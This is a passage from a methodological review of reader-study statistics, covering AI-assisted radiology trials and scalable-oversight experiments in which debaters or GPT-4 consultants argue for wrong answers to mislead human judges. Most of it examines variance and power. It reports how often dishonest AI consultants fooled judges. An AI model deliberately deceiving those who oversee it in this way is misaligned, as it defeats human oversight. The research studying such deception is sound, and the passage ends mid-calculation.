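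### Breast ultrasound

*Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had fewer readers and many more cases. Six radiologists read 258 ultrasound examinations, half showing a cancer and half a benign lesion. They first read all the examinations unaided. Two weeks later, they read them again in a new random order with Vis-BUS, a program that draws a box around the lesion and scores it from -100 (definitely benign) to +100 (definitely malignant).

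For each case, the radiologists decided whether to recall the patient for a biopsy or other tests and scored the lesion on the same scale as the program. Kwon and colleagues calculated the AUC from the scores and everything else from the recall decisions. They analyzed the AUC with the Obuchowski-Rockette model and the decisions with generalized linear mixed models, a form of regression that can also treat readers and cases as random.

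The average AUC rose from 0.921 to 0.953, a gain of 0.032 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.050). Accuracy rose from 79.1% to 83.9%, a gain of 4.8 points (-2.4 to 11.9). Sensitivity rose by 2.1 points (-1.6 to 5.6) and specificity by 7.6 (-0.5 to 15.8). The intervals for these last three gains all include zero.

The paper's subtitle reports no "significant change in diagnostic accuracy", which is easy to misread as no change. The interval allows for a small loss, but also for a gain of nearly 12 points, which would matter a great deal. Kwon and colleagues had chosen the number of cases to detect an AUC gain of 0.03, and accuracy is a noisier measure here because the readers' decisions changed in such different ways:

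| Reader (years of experience) | AUC | Sensitivity (points) | Specificity (points) | Accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (17) | +0.008 | +6.2 | -11.6 | -2.7 |
| 2 (1) | +0.024 | -2.3 | +21.0 | +9.3 |
| 3 (14) | +0.043 | +4.6 | +7.8 | +6.2 |
| 4 (38) | +0.028 | +2.4 | -3.1 | -0.4 |
| 5 (1) | +0.051 | +0.8 | +20.1 | +10.5 |
| 6 (1) | +0.034 | +0.8 | +11.6 | +6.2 |

Every reader's AUC rose with the program, but the two most experienced radiologists recalled more patients with benign lesions when they had it, and the other four recalled fewer. This is a large arm-by-reader interaction, though six readers are too few to show that experience caused it.

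The benefit also depended on whether the program judged the lesion correctly. Vis-BUS misjudged 33 of the 258 lesions. On those, the radiologists were right in 90 of 198 readings without the program (45%) and in 71 of 198 with it (36%). The overall accuracy figures imply that on the other 225 lesions, their accuracy rose from about 84% to 91%. A set of cases with a larger share of lesions that the program misjudged would therefore have produced a smaller average gain, or none.

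The radiologists also read faster with the program. Kwon and colleagues report that the median time per case, pooled over all readings, fell from 6.0 to 3.0 seconds. They tested this with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares pairs of readings and treats the pairs as independent, so this analysis is also outside the MRMC framework. The pooled figure is hard to reconcile with the individual ones. Five of the six radiologists had medians below six seconds even without the program, and only reader 1's median fell by more than a second, from 9 to 3. The radiologists were also seeing the cases for the second time when they used the program, which could by itself have made them faster.

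### How the AUC can rise while decisions stay the same

The AUC reflects a reader's whole ranking, while a decision depends only on which side of a threshold each patient falls. Suppose a radiologist recalls everyone who scores above 0:

| Patient | Score without AI | Score with AI | Recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer A | 80 | 80 | both times |
| Cancer B | 20 | 60 | both times |
| Benign C | 40 | 10 | both times |
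| Benign D | -50 | -50 | neither time |

Without AI, the radiologist ranks three of the four cancer-benign pairs correctly, for an AUC of 0.75. With AI, the radiologist ranks all four correctly, and the AUC rises to 1. Accuracy stays at 75% because the radiologist recalls A, B and C both times.

AI assistance can also change a reader's threshold for recalling patients. In the ultrasound study, Reader 1 ranked patients slightly better with the program but recalled more of them, and the extra false alarms outweighed the extra cancers found. The same shift would reduce accuracy more in a clinic with few cancers than it did in the study, where half the lesions were malignant.

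Vis-BUS makes the AUC harder to interpret because it displays its own score before the radiologist enters one. A radiologist who is going to recall a patient anyway may accept the program's score. That can improve the radiologist's ranking of patients without changing what happens to any of them. The AUC in the assisted arm then partly measures the program. The same could happen in an oversight experiment that shows readers an AI system's confidence rating before asking for theirs.

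### What the FDA recommends

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. Its *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) gives nonbinding recommendations for testing programs that point out possible abnormalities on medical images. The recommendations exclude programs built for diagnosis or triage, but they address problems that arise in any study of assisted readers.

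The FDA recommends an MRMC study with confidence intervals that account for variation among readers, among cases and, where it matters, in the reference answers. It prefers a primary measure based on the whole ranking of cases, such as the AUC, with sensitivity and specificity reported alongside. Sensitivity and specificity should come from an explicit decision, such as recall or no recall, rather than a cutoff the analyst later applies to the ratings. The ultrasound study follows this advice. The stroke study uses explicit decisions, but its AUC doesn't appear to use any finer rating.

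Researchers should also set their measures, analysis and criteria for success before they start, and justify the numbers of readers and cases. The cases must be separate from those used to develop the software. The experts who establish the reference answers should not also be readers. Researchers may include extra difficult cases, but the FDA advises against picking cases according to how well the software does on them. A developer could raise or lower the average benefit by changing the mix of the program's 33 errors and 225 successes.

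### One sitting or two

In a sequential design, a reader judges a case alone and then, in the same sitting, sees the AI output and can revise that judgment. Little else changes between the two judgments, so random variation within the reader is small and the comparison is precise. The design suits software that readers are meant to consult after making their own judgment.

Having readers judge each case first without AI and then with it has two weaknesses. Readers have spent more time with the case by the second judgment, so some of the improvement may come from thinking longer. And readers who know that help is coming may put less effort into the first judgment, which exaggerates the benefit. To address the second problem, the FDA suggests withholding the AI output for a random fraction of cases and telling readers whether they will see it only after they have recorded their unaided judgment.

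In a crossover design, readers judge half the cases with AI and half without, then switch which half gets AI in a second session. Suppose AI adds two points of accuracy and practice adds three points in the second session. If every reader worked unaided first, AI would appear to add five points. In a crossover, half the readings with AI and half the readings without it come from the second session, so practice raises both averages equally and the estimate is two points. The drawbacks are the need for a second session and more random variation, because readers' performance varies from day to day.

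The stroke study used a crossover design. Nine doctors left early, but this did not unbalance the sessions, because each had read cases both with and without AI in the first session. However, the study could not compare these doctors' assisted and unassisted readings case by case, because the readings were of different patients.

The ultrasound study had two sessions in a fixed order, first unaided and then aided, two weeks apart. Kwon and colleagues defend this as a sequential design, which they say reduces variation within readers and keeps the program from influencing the unaided readings. The fixed order does prevent that influence, but the reduced variation comes from making both judgments in one sitting. With a two-week gap, their design has the extra variation of a crossover without its protection against practice effects, and they acknowledge that a crossover would have guarded better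 against memory effects. Novak, Hollowday and colleagues (2024) planned a similar study in *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence-assisted image analysis on the diagnostic accuracy*, with 18 clinicians reading 500 X-rays for fractures, first unaided and then with AI a month later.

The gap between sessions, called a washout period, gives readers time to forget the cases. A crossover needs it too, because a doctor who remembers where the software marked a clot in the first session is not really unaided in the second. The FDA recommends at least four weeks and asks for supporting data from anyone who uses a different gap. Both studies allowed about two weeks. Nobody knows how much the shorter gap matters, and it may matter little because radiologists see so many similar images.

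Using different readers in each arm removes the memory problem. But differences in skill between the two groups no longer cancel out, so the study needs many more readers.

### Case sets enriched with disease

Breast cancer is rare among women who attend screening. In a large American trial that compared digital with film mammograms, 0.8% of the women with dense breasts had it. A random sample of 258 such women would include about two cancers, too few to measure sensitivity. Researchers therefore enrich their case sets with patients who have the disease they are studying. In both AI studies, half the patients had the disease, although Nagaratnam and colleagues put the usual share of large blockages among suspected strokes at 20 to 25%.

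Because of enrichment, some results don't apply outside the study, such as the share of recalled patients who have cancer. With the ultrasound study's assisted sensitivity of 96.3% and specificity of 71.6%, that share would be 77% if half of all patients had cancer, but 3% if one in a hundred did. An analyst can correct for this with simple arithmetic if sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

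Readers who expect more disease tend to report more of it. *Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall* (2016) isolates this effect by having 33 radiologists search the same 47 chest X-rays while varying the clinical history that shaped how much disease they expected. Willis (2012) found signs of a similar shift in clinical data on junior doctors, who seemed to adjust their threshold to the results of earlier X-rays.

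In *Impact of Prevalence and Case Distribution in Lab-based Diagnostic Imaging Studies*, Gallas, Chen and colleagues ran five reader studies with images from the American trial, varied the share of cancers, and told the radiologists roughly what mix to expect. The table gives the digital mammogram results from the three studies whose healthy patients resembled a screening population. The first row shows the original trial.

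| Share with cancer | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% (clinical trial) | 57% | 91% | 0.78 |
| 11% (laboratory) | 68% | 61% | 0.70 |
| 27% (laboratory) | 72% | 59% | 0.72 |
| 46% (laboratory) | 75% | 53% | 0.71 |

In the laboratory, radiologists recalled patients more readily when a higher share of cases were cancers, but their AUC hardly changed. This stability is the main argument for using the AUC with an enriched set. However, Gallas and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the AUC for detecting blood clots in the lungs differed between sets with 20% and 60% disease.

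Oversight experiments are also enriched. A consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time is probably wrong far more often than an AI system in ordinary use, and readers who know this have reason to be more suspicious than they would be at work.

### Readers in the laboratory and in the clinic

Specificity drops by 30 points from the trial to the laboratory, the biggest change in the table. The share of cancers is only one possible reason. Radiologists in the trial could also compare each mammogram with earlier ones, and their decisions affected real women.

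*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) compared how radiologists read the same mammograms in the clinic and in a laboratory. Over nine months, the researchers added 100 mammograms, 50 of them with cancers, to the normal work of a hospital's screening service. Cancers still made up only about 1% of what the radiologists saw. Six of the 14 radiologists later read all 100 in a laboratory session. They missed 12% of the cancers there, while the service had missed 30%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the service had missed. The false alarm rate was higher in the laboratory (27%) than in the clinic (20%), but the difference was not significant.

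The result is striking, but the study has weaknesses. Only one radiologist read each case in the clinic, and the significance test treats the six laboratory readings of each cancer as independent. Evans and colleagues also could not separate the effect of the share of cancers from the effect of the setting, because raising the share to 50% in a real clinic would have revealed the experiment. They doubt that motivation explains the result, since radiologists should try harder when they believe the patients are real.

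Readers may still behave differently when they know that no patient will be affected. In *Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, five experienced readers who could recall as many women as they liked recalled between 18.5% and 34.0% of the cases, compared with a norm of about 10% for first screenings in Australian clinics. The paper suggests that they may have recalled more because nobody would actually be called back, or because they expected the set to be enriched with cancers.

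Such changes would cancel from the comparison if they affected both arms equally. Gallas and colleagues could check this because the trial had found a clear advantage for digital over film mammograms in women with dense breasts, with AUCs of 0.78 and 0.68. In all five of their laboratory studies, film did slightly better instead. This may have little to do with behavior. The films were more than ten years old, the original software for processing the digital images was no longer available, and the monitors were not calibrated. The trial may also have overestimated digital's advantage, since its estimate came from a subgroup that stood out for its large difference. Still, a laboratory comparison can miss a difference that a clinical trial found, even when it uses images from the same patients.

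### Dividing the cases among readers

A fully crossed study gets the most power from a given number of cases, but each reader has to judge every case in both arms, which is a lot of work. In a split-plot design, researchers divide the readers and cases into groups, and each group of readers judges only its own cases, in both arms. Each group is a small crossed study, so reader skill and case difficulty still cancel out within it. Gallas and colleagues divided the 20 radiologists in each of their studies into four groups of five.

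For a given number of readings, a split-plot study is usually more precise because it includes more cases, with fewer radiologists reading each one. The ultrasound study collected 3,096 readings from six radiologists and 258 cases. Two groups of three radiologists could have covered 516 cases with the same number of readings, each group reading half.

Gallas (2022), in *Tutorial on Reader Study Designs and MRMC Analysis*, compares one of the split-plot mammogram studies with a projected crossed study, also with 20 readers. The split-plot study had a standard error of 0.023 for the AUC with 3,480 readings, while the crossed study would have had a standard error of 0.041 with 8,700. Much of the split-plot study's advantage comes from including 80 cancers instead of 30, but someone has to find the additional cases and establish the right answer for each.

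The groups also cannot be too small. Gallas suggests that each reader judge at least 20 cases with the disease and 20 without, so that the study can estimate individual performance, and that at least three readers judge each case, so that it can estimate how much readers differ. The stroke study had plenty of readers for each case but only half the suggested number of cases.

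## Human debaters and hidden stories: the New York University experiment

Researchers at New York University twice failed to find a benefit from debate before finding one in a third experiment. In all three, people who had read a story argued for different answers to a question about it, and a judge who had not read it in full chose between the answers. The questions came from QuALITY, the reading test that Bowman and colleagues also used.

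Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave 194 online workers 90 seconds per question. In one arm the workers had only the story to search, in a second they also had short quotes supporting each answer, and in a third they had the quotes and a written argument for each side. Accuracy was 63% to 70% with the story alone, 72% to 74% with quotes, and 68% to 72% with quotes and arguments, depending on how the researchers picked the wrong answer. The quotes improved accuracy, but adding arguments did not improve it further. In a survey afterwards, nearly a quarter of the workers said they mistrusted and ignored the arguments.

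In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested whether adding a rebuttal to each argument would help judges. They hired 32 freelance judges, kept the 16 who did best in a pilot, and allowed five minutes per judgment. Judges could abstain, and partway through the experiment the researchers strengthened the incentive to abstain when unsure.

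| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak incentive to abstain, quotes only | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Weak incentive to abstain, quotes and debate | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Strong incentive to abstain, quotes only | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Strong incentive to abstain, quotes and debate | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

Debate made no significant difference under either incentive. The test was an analysis of variance across judges, which treats the judges as a sample and the questions as fixed. With so few judges, it may have missed a modest benefit or harm.

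### A judge who cannot see the story

In both experiments the judges could skim the story, so they may have had little need for the arguments. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the story from the judges, who saw only what the debaters wrote and the passages they quoted. In each round a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 of verbatim quotation, which the software highlighted as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to end the debate.

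After each round, the judge stated a probability for each answer. The judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the final probability on the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each additional round the judge had requested. A judge who requests two more rounds and ends at 90% scores -0.25 if the favored answer is correct and -3.42 if it is wrong. A judge who stops immediately at 50% scores -1.

In the consultancy arm, the consultant had a 50% chance of defending the correct answer and could write twice as much per round as a debater, so the judge received as much text as in a debate. The experiment had no unassisted arm, because a judge who can't see the story can only guess, so it compares two kinds of help.

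Nineteen people took part, as both debaters and judges: 12 undergraduates from the university's debate team, six members of the research team and a master's student. In two further arms, the language model GPT-4 replaced the human debaters or consultant, while the judges remained human. Michael and colleagues collected 413 sessions, each with one judge and one question.

| Arm | Sessions | Accuracy | Average rounds | Average score |
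|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | -0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | -1.24 |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | -1.20 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | -1.16 |

Human debate beat human consultancy by ten points (p = 0.04) and took fewer rounds. It was also the only arm in which judges scored better on average than they would have by stopping immediately at 50/50 odds. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 was poor at deceiving judges, who were correct 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one.

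Michael and colleagues conclude that as experts become more skilled, debate works better and consultancy works worse, but their data are only weak evidence for this. Debate was ten points ahead of consultancy with human experts and two points behind with GPT-4. The standard error of this 12-point change is about eight points even if all the sessions are independent (p = 0.15).

### How little extra uncertainty the result can absorb

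Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the sessions are not independent. They drew several questions from each story, ran more than one debate on some questions, and had a changing group of participants. Their main test does not account for any of this.

A p-value of 0.04 means that the difference is about 2.05 times its standard error, and significance at the 5% level requires 1.96 times. Since variance is the square of the standard error, the result stops being significant if the true variance of the difference is more than (2.05/1.96)², or about 1.1, times what the test assumed.

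The result is just as sensitive to individual judgments. The published percentages fit 130 correct judgments in 154 debates and 71 in 96 consultancies. If one of those 130 judgments had been wrong, the p-value would have been 0.06.

Even if the difference were no longer statistically significant, ten points would still be the best estimate of its size, and the researchers had expected this particular difference before they ran the experiment. But the 95% interval runs from about zero to 20 points even if the sessions are treated as independent, and anything they have in common could widen it.

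When sessions come in groups of m and the outcomes within a group have correlation ρ, the variance of an arm's average is 1 + (m - 1)ρ times what it would be with independent sessions. Consultancy contributes about 70% of the variance of the difference, because it has fewer sessions and its accuracy is closer to 50%. The table gives the approximate correlation that would add 10% to the variance, allowing for uneven groups of questions and stories. The last row assumes that all 19 participants did an equal share of the consulting.

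| What the sessions share | Sessions per group, debate | Sessions per group, consultancy | Correlation that adds 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.14 |
| Story | 2.9 | 1.9 | 0.08 |
| Consultant | | 5 | 0.03 |

These figures assume that nothing cancels between the arms, but a story's general difficulty cancels if the story appears in both. That leaves the arm-by-story interaction and the difficulty of any stories that appear in only one arm.

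In this experiment, the advantage of debate over consultancy probably varied by question (an arm-by-question interaction). Michael and colleagues examined the sessions in which judges were wrong and found that in 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge never got the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent could have quoted it. Debate should therefore help most on questions that one hidden passage settles, and less on those where both sides can quote something plausible.

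### Differences among judges

As a check, Michael and colleagues fitted a logistic model, a regression for outcomes that are either right or wrong:

log odds of a correct judgment = average + arm + judge + arm-by-judge

The two judge terms are random. The estimated odds of a correct judgment are about twice as high in human debate as in human consultancy (p = 0.0487). With 1% more variance, the difference would no longer be significant.

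Even 0.0487 may be slightly too low. Software for such models usually calculates p-values as if the variation among judges were known exactly, but here it was estimated from at most 19 judges. If all the uncertainty came from differences among judges, a t test with 18 degrees of freedom would give p = 0.064. The appropriate value probably lies between the two.

Accuracy varied between judges. The two best, both researchers on the project, were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged. The others were right in about 94 of 118, or 80%, so the average depends substantially on who was on the panel. The 80% isn't directly comparable with the 74% for consultancy, because the consultancy figure includes any consultancies the two researchers judged.

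Judges differed most in AI consultancy. The model's estimates imply that a judge one standard deviation above average would be right 97% of the time in that arm, and a judge one standard deviation below average 52% of the time. These figures are very rough because the arm had only 76 sessions. Some judges may have learned how to catch GPT-4 lying. In feedback sessions, participants recommended asking GPT-4 to summarize the whole story, because its summary sometimes gave away the right answer.

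### Did the questions matter?

The logistic model has no terms for stories, questions or debaters. Michael and colleagues use a separate check to defend leaving out stories and questions. If some questions are much easier than others, sessions on the same question should tend to have the same outcome, so correctness should vary less within a question than across the whole arm. For human debate, the overall variance is 0.13, while the average variance within a question is 0.15, as is the variance within a story. They take this to suggest that the choice of story or question does not strongly determine the outcome.

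The check has very little data behind it. With an average of 1.45 debates per question, there were about 107 questions, and at most 48 of them had more than one debate. Only those questions can be used to estimate variance within a question.

If all 48 had exactly two debates, the variance within a pair would be 0 when both judges were right or both were wrong, and 0.5 when only one was right. An average of 0.15 would then mean that the judges differed in about 14 of the 48 pairs. Its standard error would be about 0.033, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.09 to 0.21.

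A correlation of 0.14 between debates on the same question, enough to add the critical 10%, would lower the expected variance within a question from 0.13 to 0.11. A correlation of 0.3 would lower it to 0.09. Both values are well inside the interval, so the check rules out only very large differences between questions. The comparison within stories uses more sessions, but it could not detect a correlation of 0.08 either, because that would lower the expected variance only from 0.13 to 0.12.

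There is some reason to expect the questions to differ only modestly, because Michael and colleagues removed the easiest ones. They used only questions that most people had answered wrongly after 45 seconds with the story and that needed more than a sentence or two of context. But the variances do not show that the remaining questions are alike.

### Debaters as a third random factor

The results of a debate experiment vary with the people who write the arguments, as well as with the readers and cases. Another university's debaters might lie better or quote more carefully, so finding out whether debate works in general requires treating these 19 debaters as a sample too.

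Trials of psychotherapy have the same structure, with therapists in place of debaters. Walwyn, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Factorial Designs for Trials of Therapist‐Delivered Interventions*, treat the therapy as a fixed factor and the therapist as a random one. In one example, 16 therapists each deliver two therapies, to 320 patients in all. The correct test compares the difference between the therapies with the therapy-by-therapist interaction, which has 15 degrees of freedom. Testing against the variation among patients would use 288 degrees of freedom and would understate the uncertainty if therapists differ in how much better they do with one of the therapies.

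*Implementation of Cognitive Therapy for PTSD in routine clinical care* cites estimates that therapists account for 5% to 9% of the variation in patients' outcomes, although several trials with a strict protocol found no effect. If consultants likewise accounted for 5% of the variation in whether judges were right, the variance of the difference between debate and consultancy would rise by about 14%, which alone would make the main result non-significant.

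The comparison with therapists is imperfect because a good therapist helps every patient, while a persuasive consultant helps the judge when honest and misleads the judge when lying. When sides are assigned at random, the effects of persuasiveness on judges' accuracy therefore tend to cancel out. A consultant who is convincing when honest but unconvincing when lying raises accuracy, because judges then do well in both cases. One who lies well but explains the truth badly lowers it.

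Balancing participants between the arms would also help. *Assessing potential sources of clustering in individually randomised trials* reports simulations in which tests that ignored therapists had the right error rate, about 5%, provided that each therapist treated both arms equally. The simulated therapists differed in skill, but none was better at one treatment than the other. The New York experiment did not have even this balance, because its participants changed over time and its arms did not run at the same time.

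The effect of the debaters is also hard to separate from the effect of the story. Usually only two or three people read a given story, and they argued all the questions about it. If judges did well on one story, the story may have been easy or its debaters may have been unusually clear.

### Debates first, consultancies later

Data collection ran from February to August 2023. Michael and colleagues developed the consultancy arm only in June and added GPT-4 in July. Many of the human debates therefore took place before any consultancy, so any change over those months could appear as a difference between the arms.

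The bias could run in either direction. By June the judges had spent months weighing quotes from science fiction stories, which should have helped them in consultancies and made debate look less useful than it is. But they were new to questioning a lone consultant, while the consultants had already practiced arguing for wrong answers. In the one-turn experiment, workers improved by about four points between their first ten questions and their last ten, so practice could plausibly account for a good part of a ten-point difference, or hide part of a larger one. The judge terms in the logistic model don't correct for this, because they account for who judged a session but not when.

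Radiology studies deal with this by showing each reader the cases and tests in random order, as *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* describes. Walwyn and colleagues divide a trial into periods and have every therapist deliver every therapy in each period. In New York, that would have meant holding both debates and consultancies every month with the same people.

Reanalysis may fix part of the problem. The sessions are public in *Data for "Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts"* (Michael, Rein and Bowman, 2023), so an analyst could compare the consultancies only with debates from the same months, or fit a model with terms for stories, questions and debaters. The first option discards many of the debates, and the second requires estimating many terms from only 250 human sessions.

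### What a balanced experiment would have cost

A fully crossed study would not work here, because a judge who has sat through one session about a story knows too much to judge another about the same story. Judges also learned the correct answer at the end. Michael and colleagues therefore let each person judge only one question per story.

Using separate judges for each arm would avoid the problem, but it would take more judges and more judgments. For the aortic dissection example, Hillis and Schartz calculate that a study with separate readers would need 20 readers and 2,700 readings to match a crossed study with eight readers and 2,144 readings.

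Parrish and colleagues had already used a better design in their one-turn experiment. Every judge worked in every arm and every question appeared in every arm, but no judge saw the same question twice. Differences in judges' general skill and questions' general difficulty therefore cancel when the arms are compared. In the New York experiment, this design would have half the judges hear a given question as a debate and the other half hear it as a consultancy, and the halves would swap on the next question. Each debater would argue equally often in each arm and on each side.

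The main obstacle is labor. A hospital makes a scan once, and any number of radiologists can read it. In the debate experiment, judges questioned the debaters, so every judgment needed a new debate. Each debate took roughly two person-hours, and if consultancies took as long, the 250 human sessions took about 500 person-hours. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman calls the experiment a "fairly intensive many-month effort".

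If debate raises accuracy from 74% to 84%, an experiment of the same size would detect the difference slightly less than half the time, even with independent sessions. The table shows roughly what 80% power would require. The last two rows use the arm-by-judge variation from the logistic model, which implies that the benefit of debate varies between judges with a standard deviation of about ten points.

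| | Sessions | Sessions per judge | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring differences among judges | 510 | | 1,000 |
| 19 judges | 950 | 50 | 1,900 |
| 40 judges | 660 | 16 | 1,300 |

More judges would have reduced the total work, though someone would have had to recruit and train them. With 19 judges, each would have needed 50 different stories, about as many as the experiment used for its human debates. These estimates leave out how the benefit of debate may vary across stories or debaters, so the real requirement is probably higher.

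Showing one recorded debate to several judges would take much less labor, but the judges could not ask questions, and one unusually good or bad debate would affect all of them. Using AI debaters also removes most of the labor, provided they argue better than GPT-4 did in 2023.

Even a much larger version of the experiment would cover only questions about science fiction stories. Michael makes this point in a later talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, but still takes the result as evidence that developers should use debate for hard tasks once AI debaters are strong enough. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) covers science and technology, with 507 people in five experiments. They considered ten discoveries, so the study has plenty of judges but very few cases.

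## AI debaters and the transcript as a source of chance

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had language models write all the arguments, which avoided the labor that had limited the New York experiment. Again, the questions came from QuALITY and the judges could not see the story. The debaters and consultants in the main experiment were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, which is now long out of date. Each debate or consultancy lasted three rounds and was limited to 900 words in total.

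The researchers trained 30 paid judges and kept 21, dropping those who often disagreed with the rest or wrote poor explanations. They chose without looking at the correct answers, but later found that ranking the judges by agreement or by accuracy gave much the same order, so the results apply to fairly good judges.

There were four arms. In the two static arms, the judge read a finished transcript (in static consultancy, another copy of GPT-4-Turbo had questioned the consultant). In the two interactive arms, the judge could ask questions between rounds. Every judge received the same 47 questions, each about a different story, but saw each one in only one arm. A rotating schedule ensured that every judge worked in all four arms and that every question appeared in all four, a balance the New York experiment lacked. The arms ran over the same four weeks, and judges did not learn whether they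 had been right.

The judges made 953 judgments, roughly 240 per arm, or about five per question in each arm. The accuracy figures in the table combine the static and interactive versions.

| What the judge saw | Judgments | Questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | about 475 | 47 | 88% |
| Consultancy | about 475 | 47 | 78% |
| Only the question and two answers | 480 | 24 | 60% |

The last row comes from a later experiment with different questions, so differences in question difficulty do not cancel. In the worst case, where every judge gives the same answer to a question, the 28-point gap between debate and no help would have a standard error of about 11 points, so the gap is too large to be explained by an easy set of questions.

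Debate beat consultancy in both the static version (p = 0.001) and the interactive version (p = 0.048). The interactive result alone is as fragile as the New York result, because 2% more variance would make it non-significant. Combined, the two versions give a difference of ten points, with a standard error of about 2.4 if the judgments are independent. The true variance could be more than four times as large and the difference would still be significant.

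Judges were equally accurate in static and interactive debate, which suggests that asking questions did little to help them. But with 240 judgments in each arm, the 95% interval for the difference extends about six points either way.

### More persuasive debaters

Khan and colleagues measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. A debater's rating depends on how often an AI judge picks its answer when it argues each side of the same questions. With AI judges, accuracy rose as debaters became more persuasive and fell as consultants became more persuasive.

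The test with human judges was smaller. It added two weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, with 519 judgments on 32 new questions. Judges were less accurate with both than in any experiment with GPT-4 debaters, where accuracy in static debate was between 86% and 92%.

Human judges, though, were about equally accurate with the two weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, despite the larger gap between their ratings. The ratings were 141 for GPT-4-Turbo, 79 for Claude 2.1 and -60 for GPT-3.5. By the Elo formula, GPT-4-Turbo should win 59% of its debates against Claude 2.1, and Claude 2.1 should win 69% against GPT-3.5. Khan and colleagues infer that different things persuade people and AI models. The evidence from human judges therefore covers one strong debater and two weak ones, tested on different questions.

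Persuasiveness can help the judge only if it favors the honest side. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) finds that models persuade better when they defend what they already believe, which could favor the honest debater whenever the model knows the right answer.

### Differences among judges and among questions

Accuracy varied less from judge to judge in debate than in consultancy. With honest consultants, it varied about as much as in debate, but with dishonest consultants some judges did far better than others. Accuracy also varied less from question to question in debate than in consultancy, although the difference was smaller.

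Part of this pattern is chance, because each judge saw about 23 debates but only about 11 dishonest consultancies. If all the judges were equally good, chance alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about seven points in debate. With dishonest consultants it would be about 14 points, assuming judges are right two thirds of the time. The raw spread therefore exaggerates how much judges differ in their ability to catch a liar. A model with a term for each judge, like the one fitted to the New York data, would separate chance from differences in ability.

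Some of the difference is probably real. As in New York, judges who got a consultancy wrong had often (74% of the time) failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Judges who are suspicious or ask better questions should do better in consultancies, but this matters less in a debate.

### When one arm is noisier than the other

The Obuchowski-Rockette model assumes that all arms have the same error variance and the same covariances, as Hillis and Schartz state. The analyst therefore averages the estimates over the arms, as Chakraborty's *Introduction to the Obuchowski-Rockette method* explains. Debate and consultancy conflict with the assumption of equal variance. Even without differences among judges, a single right-or-wrong judgment has a variance of 0.17 at 78% accuracy and 0.11 at 88%.

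Using the average variance for both arms does little harm when comparing two arms with the same judges and cases. The variance of the difference is the sum of the two arms' variances minus twice their covariance, and averaging the variances leaves that sum unchanged. The arm-by-reader mean square is calculated directly from the readers' differences between arms, so it already includes the noise from both.

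Averaging the two arms' variances distorts the interval for a single arm. Suppose the standard error is two points for debate and four for consultancy. The average variance is (4 + 16)/2 = 10, which gives both arms a standard error of about 3.2 points, too large for debate and too small for consultancy. *Obuchowski Rockette (OR) Analysis* gives a formula for a single arm's interval that uses only that arm's data.

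Comparisons among three or more arms also suffer. If a second debate arm has a standard error of two points as well, the average variance over the three arms is 8. Ignoring covariances to keep the arithmetic simple, every difference then gets the same standard error:

| Comparison | Correct standard error | With averaged variances |
|---|---|---|
| Static debate and interactive debate | 2.8 | 4.0 |
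| Either debate and consultancy | 4.5 | 4.0 |

The averaged analysis could miss a real difference between the two kinds of debate and would slightly overstate the certainty of debate's advantage over consultancy. Analyzing two arms at a time can avoid both errors.

### One debate out of many possible debates

A scan is the same for every reader, but a debate transcript is one of many the models could have written about the question. Language models generate text partly at random, so a second run may produce different quotes and a different argument. If the honest debater includes a decisive quote in one run but not the next, the judge's chance of being right changes even though the question, the models and the judge are the same.

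Transcript variance is the variance of that chance, averaged over judges, across the transcripts that the models could have written for one case in one arm. Transcripts are nested in case and arm, because a debate about one question cannot serve for another question or as a consultancy. The model for a judgment needs one more random term than the radiology version:

judgment = mean + arm + reader + case + arm-by-reader + arm-by-case + reader-by-case + transcript (within case and arm) + remaining noise

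Khan and colleagues read the transcripts behind all 161 wrong judgments. In 67% of these debates, the honest debater had chosen poor quotes, and in 25% the judge had misread or overlooked something (a debate could have several faults). Poor quotes can result from the case rather than chance. In 26% of these debates, quotes could not easily establish the correct answer, and a new debate on the same question would face the same difficulty.

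### Five judges and one transcript, or five of each

Suppose that on one question the honest debater finds the decisive quote in 80% of debates. Judges are right 95% of the time when it does and 45% of the time when it doesn't, so their average accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 45% = 85%.

The transcript variance is 0.8 × 0.2 × (0.95 - 0.45)² = 0.040. The noise from individual judgments of a given transcript averages 0.0875. If five judges read the same transcript, only the second part shrinks:

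variance with one transcript = 0.040 + 0.0875/5 = 0.0575

If each judge reads a separate transcript, both parts shrink:

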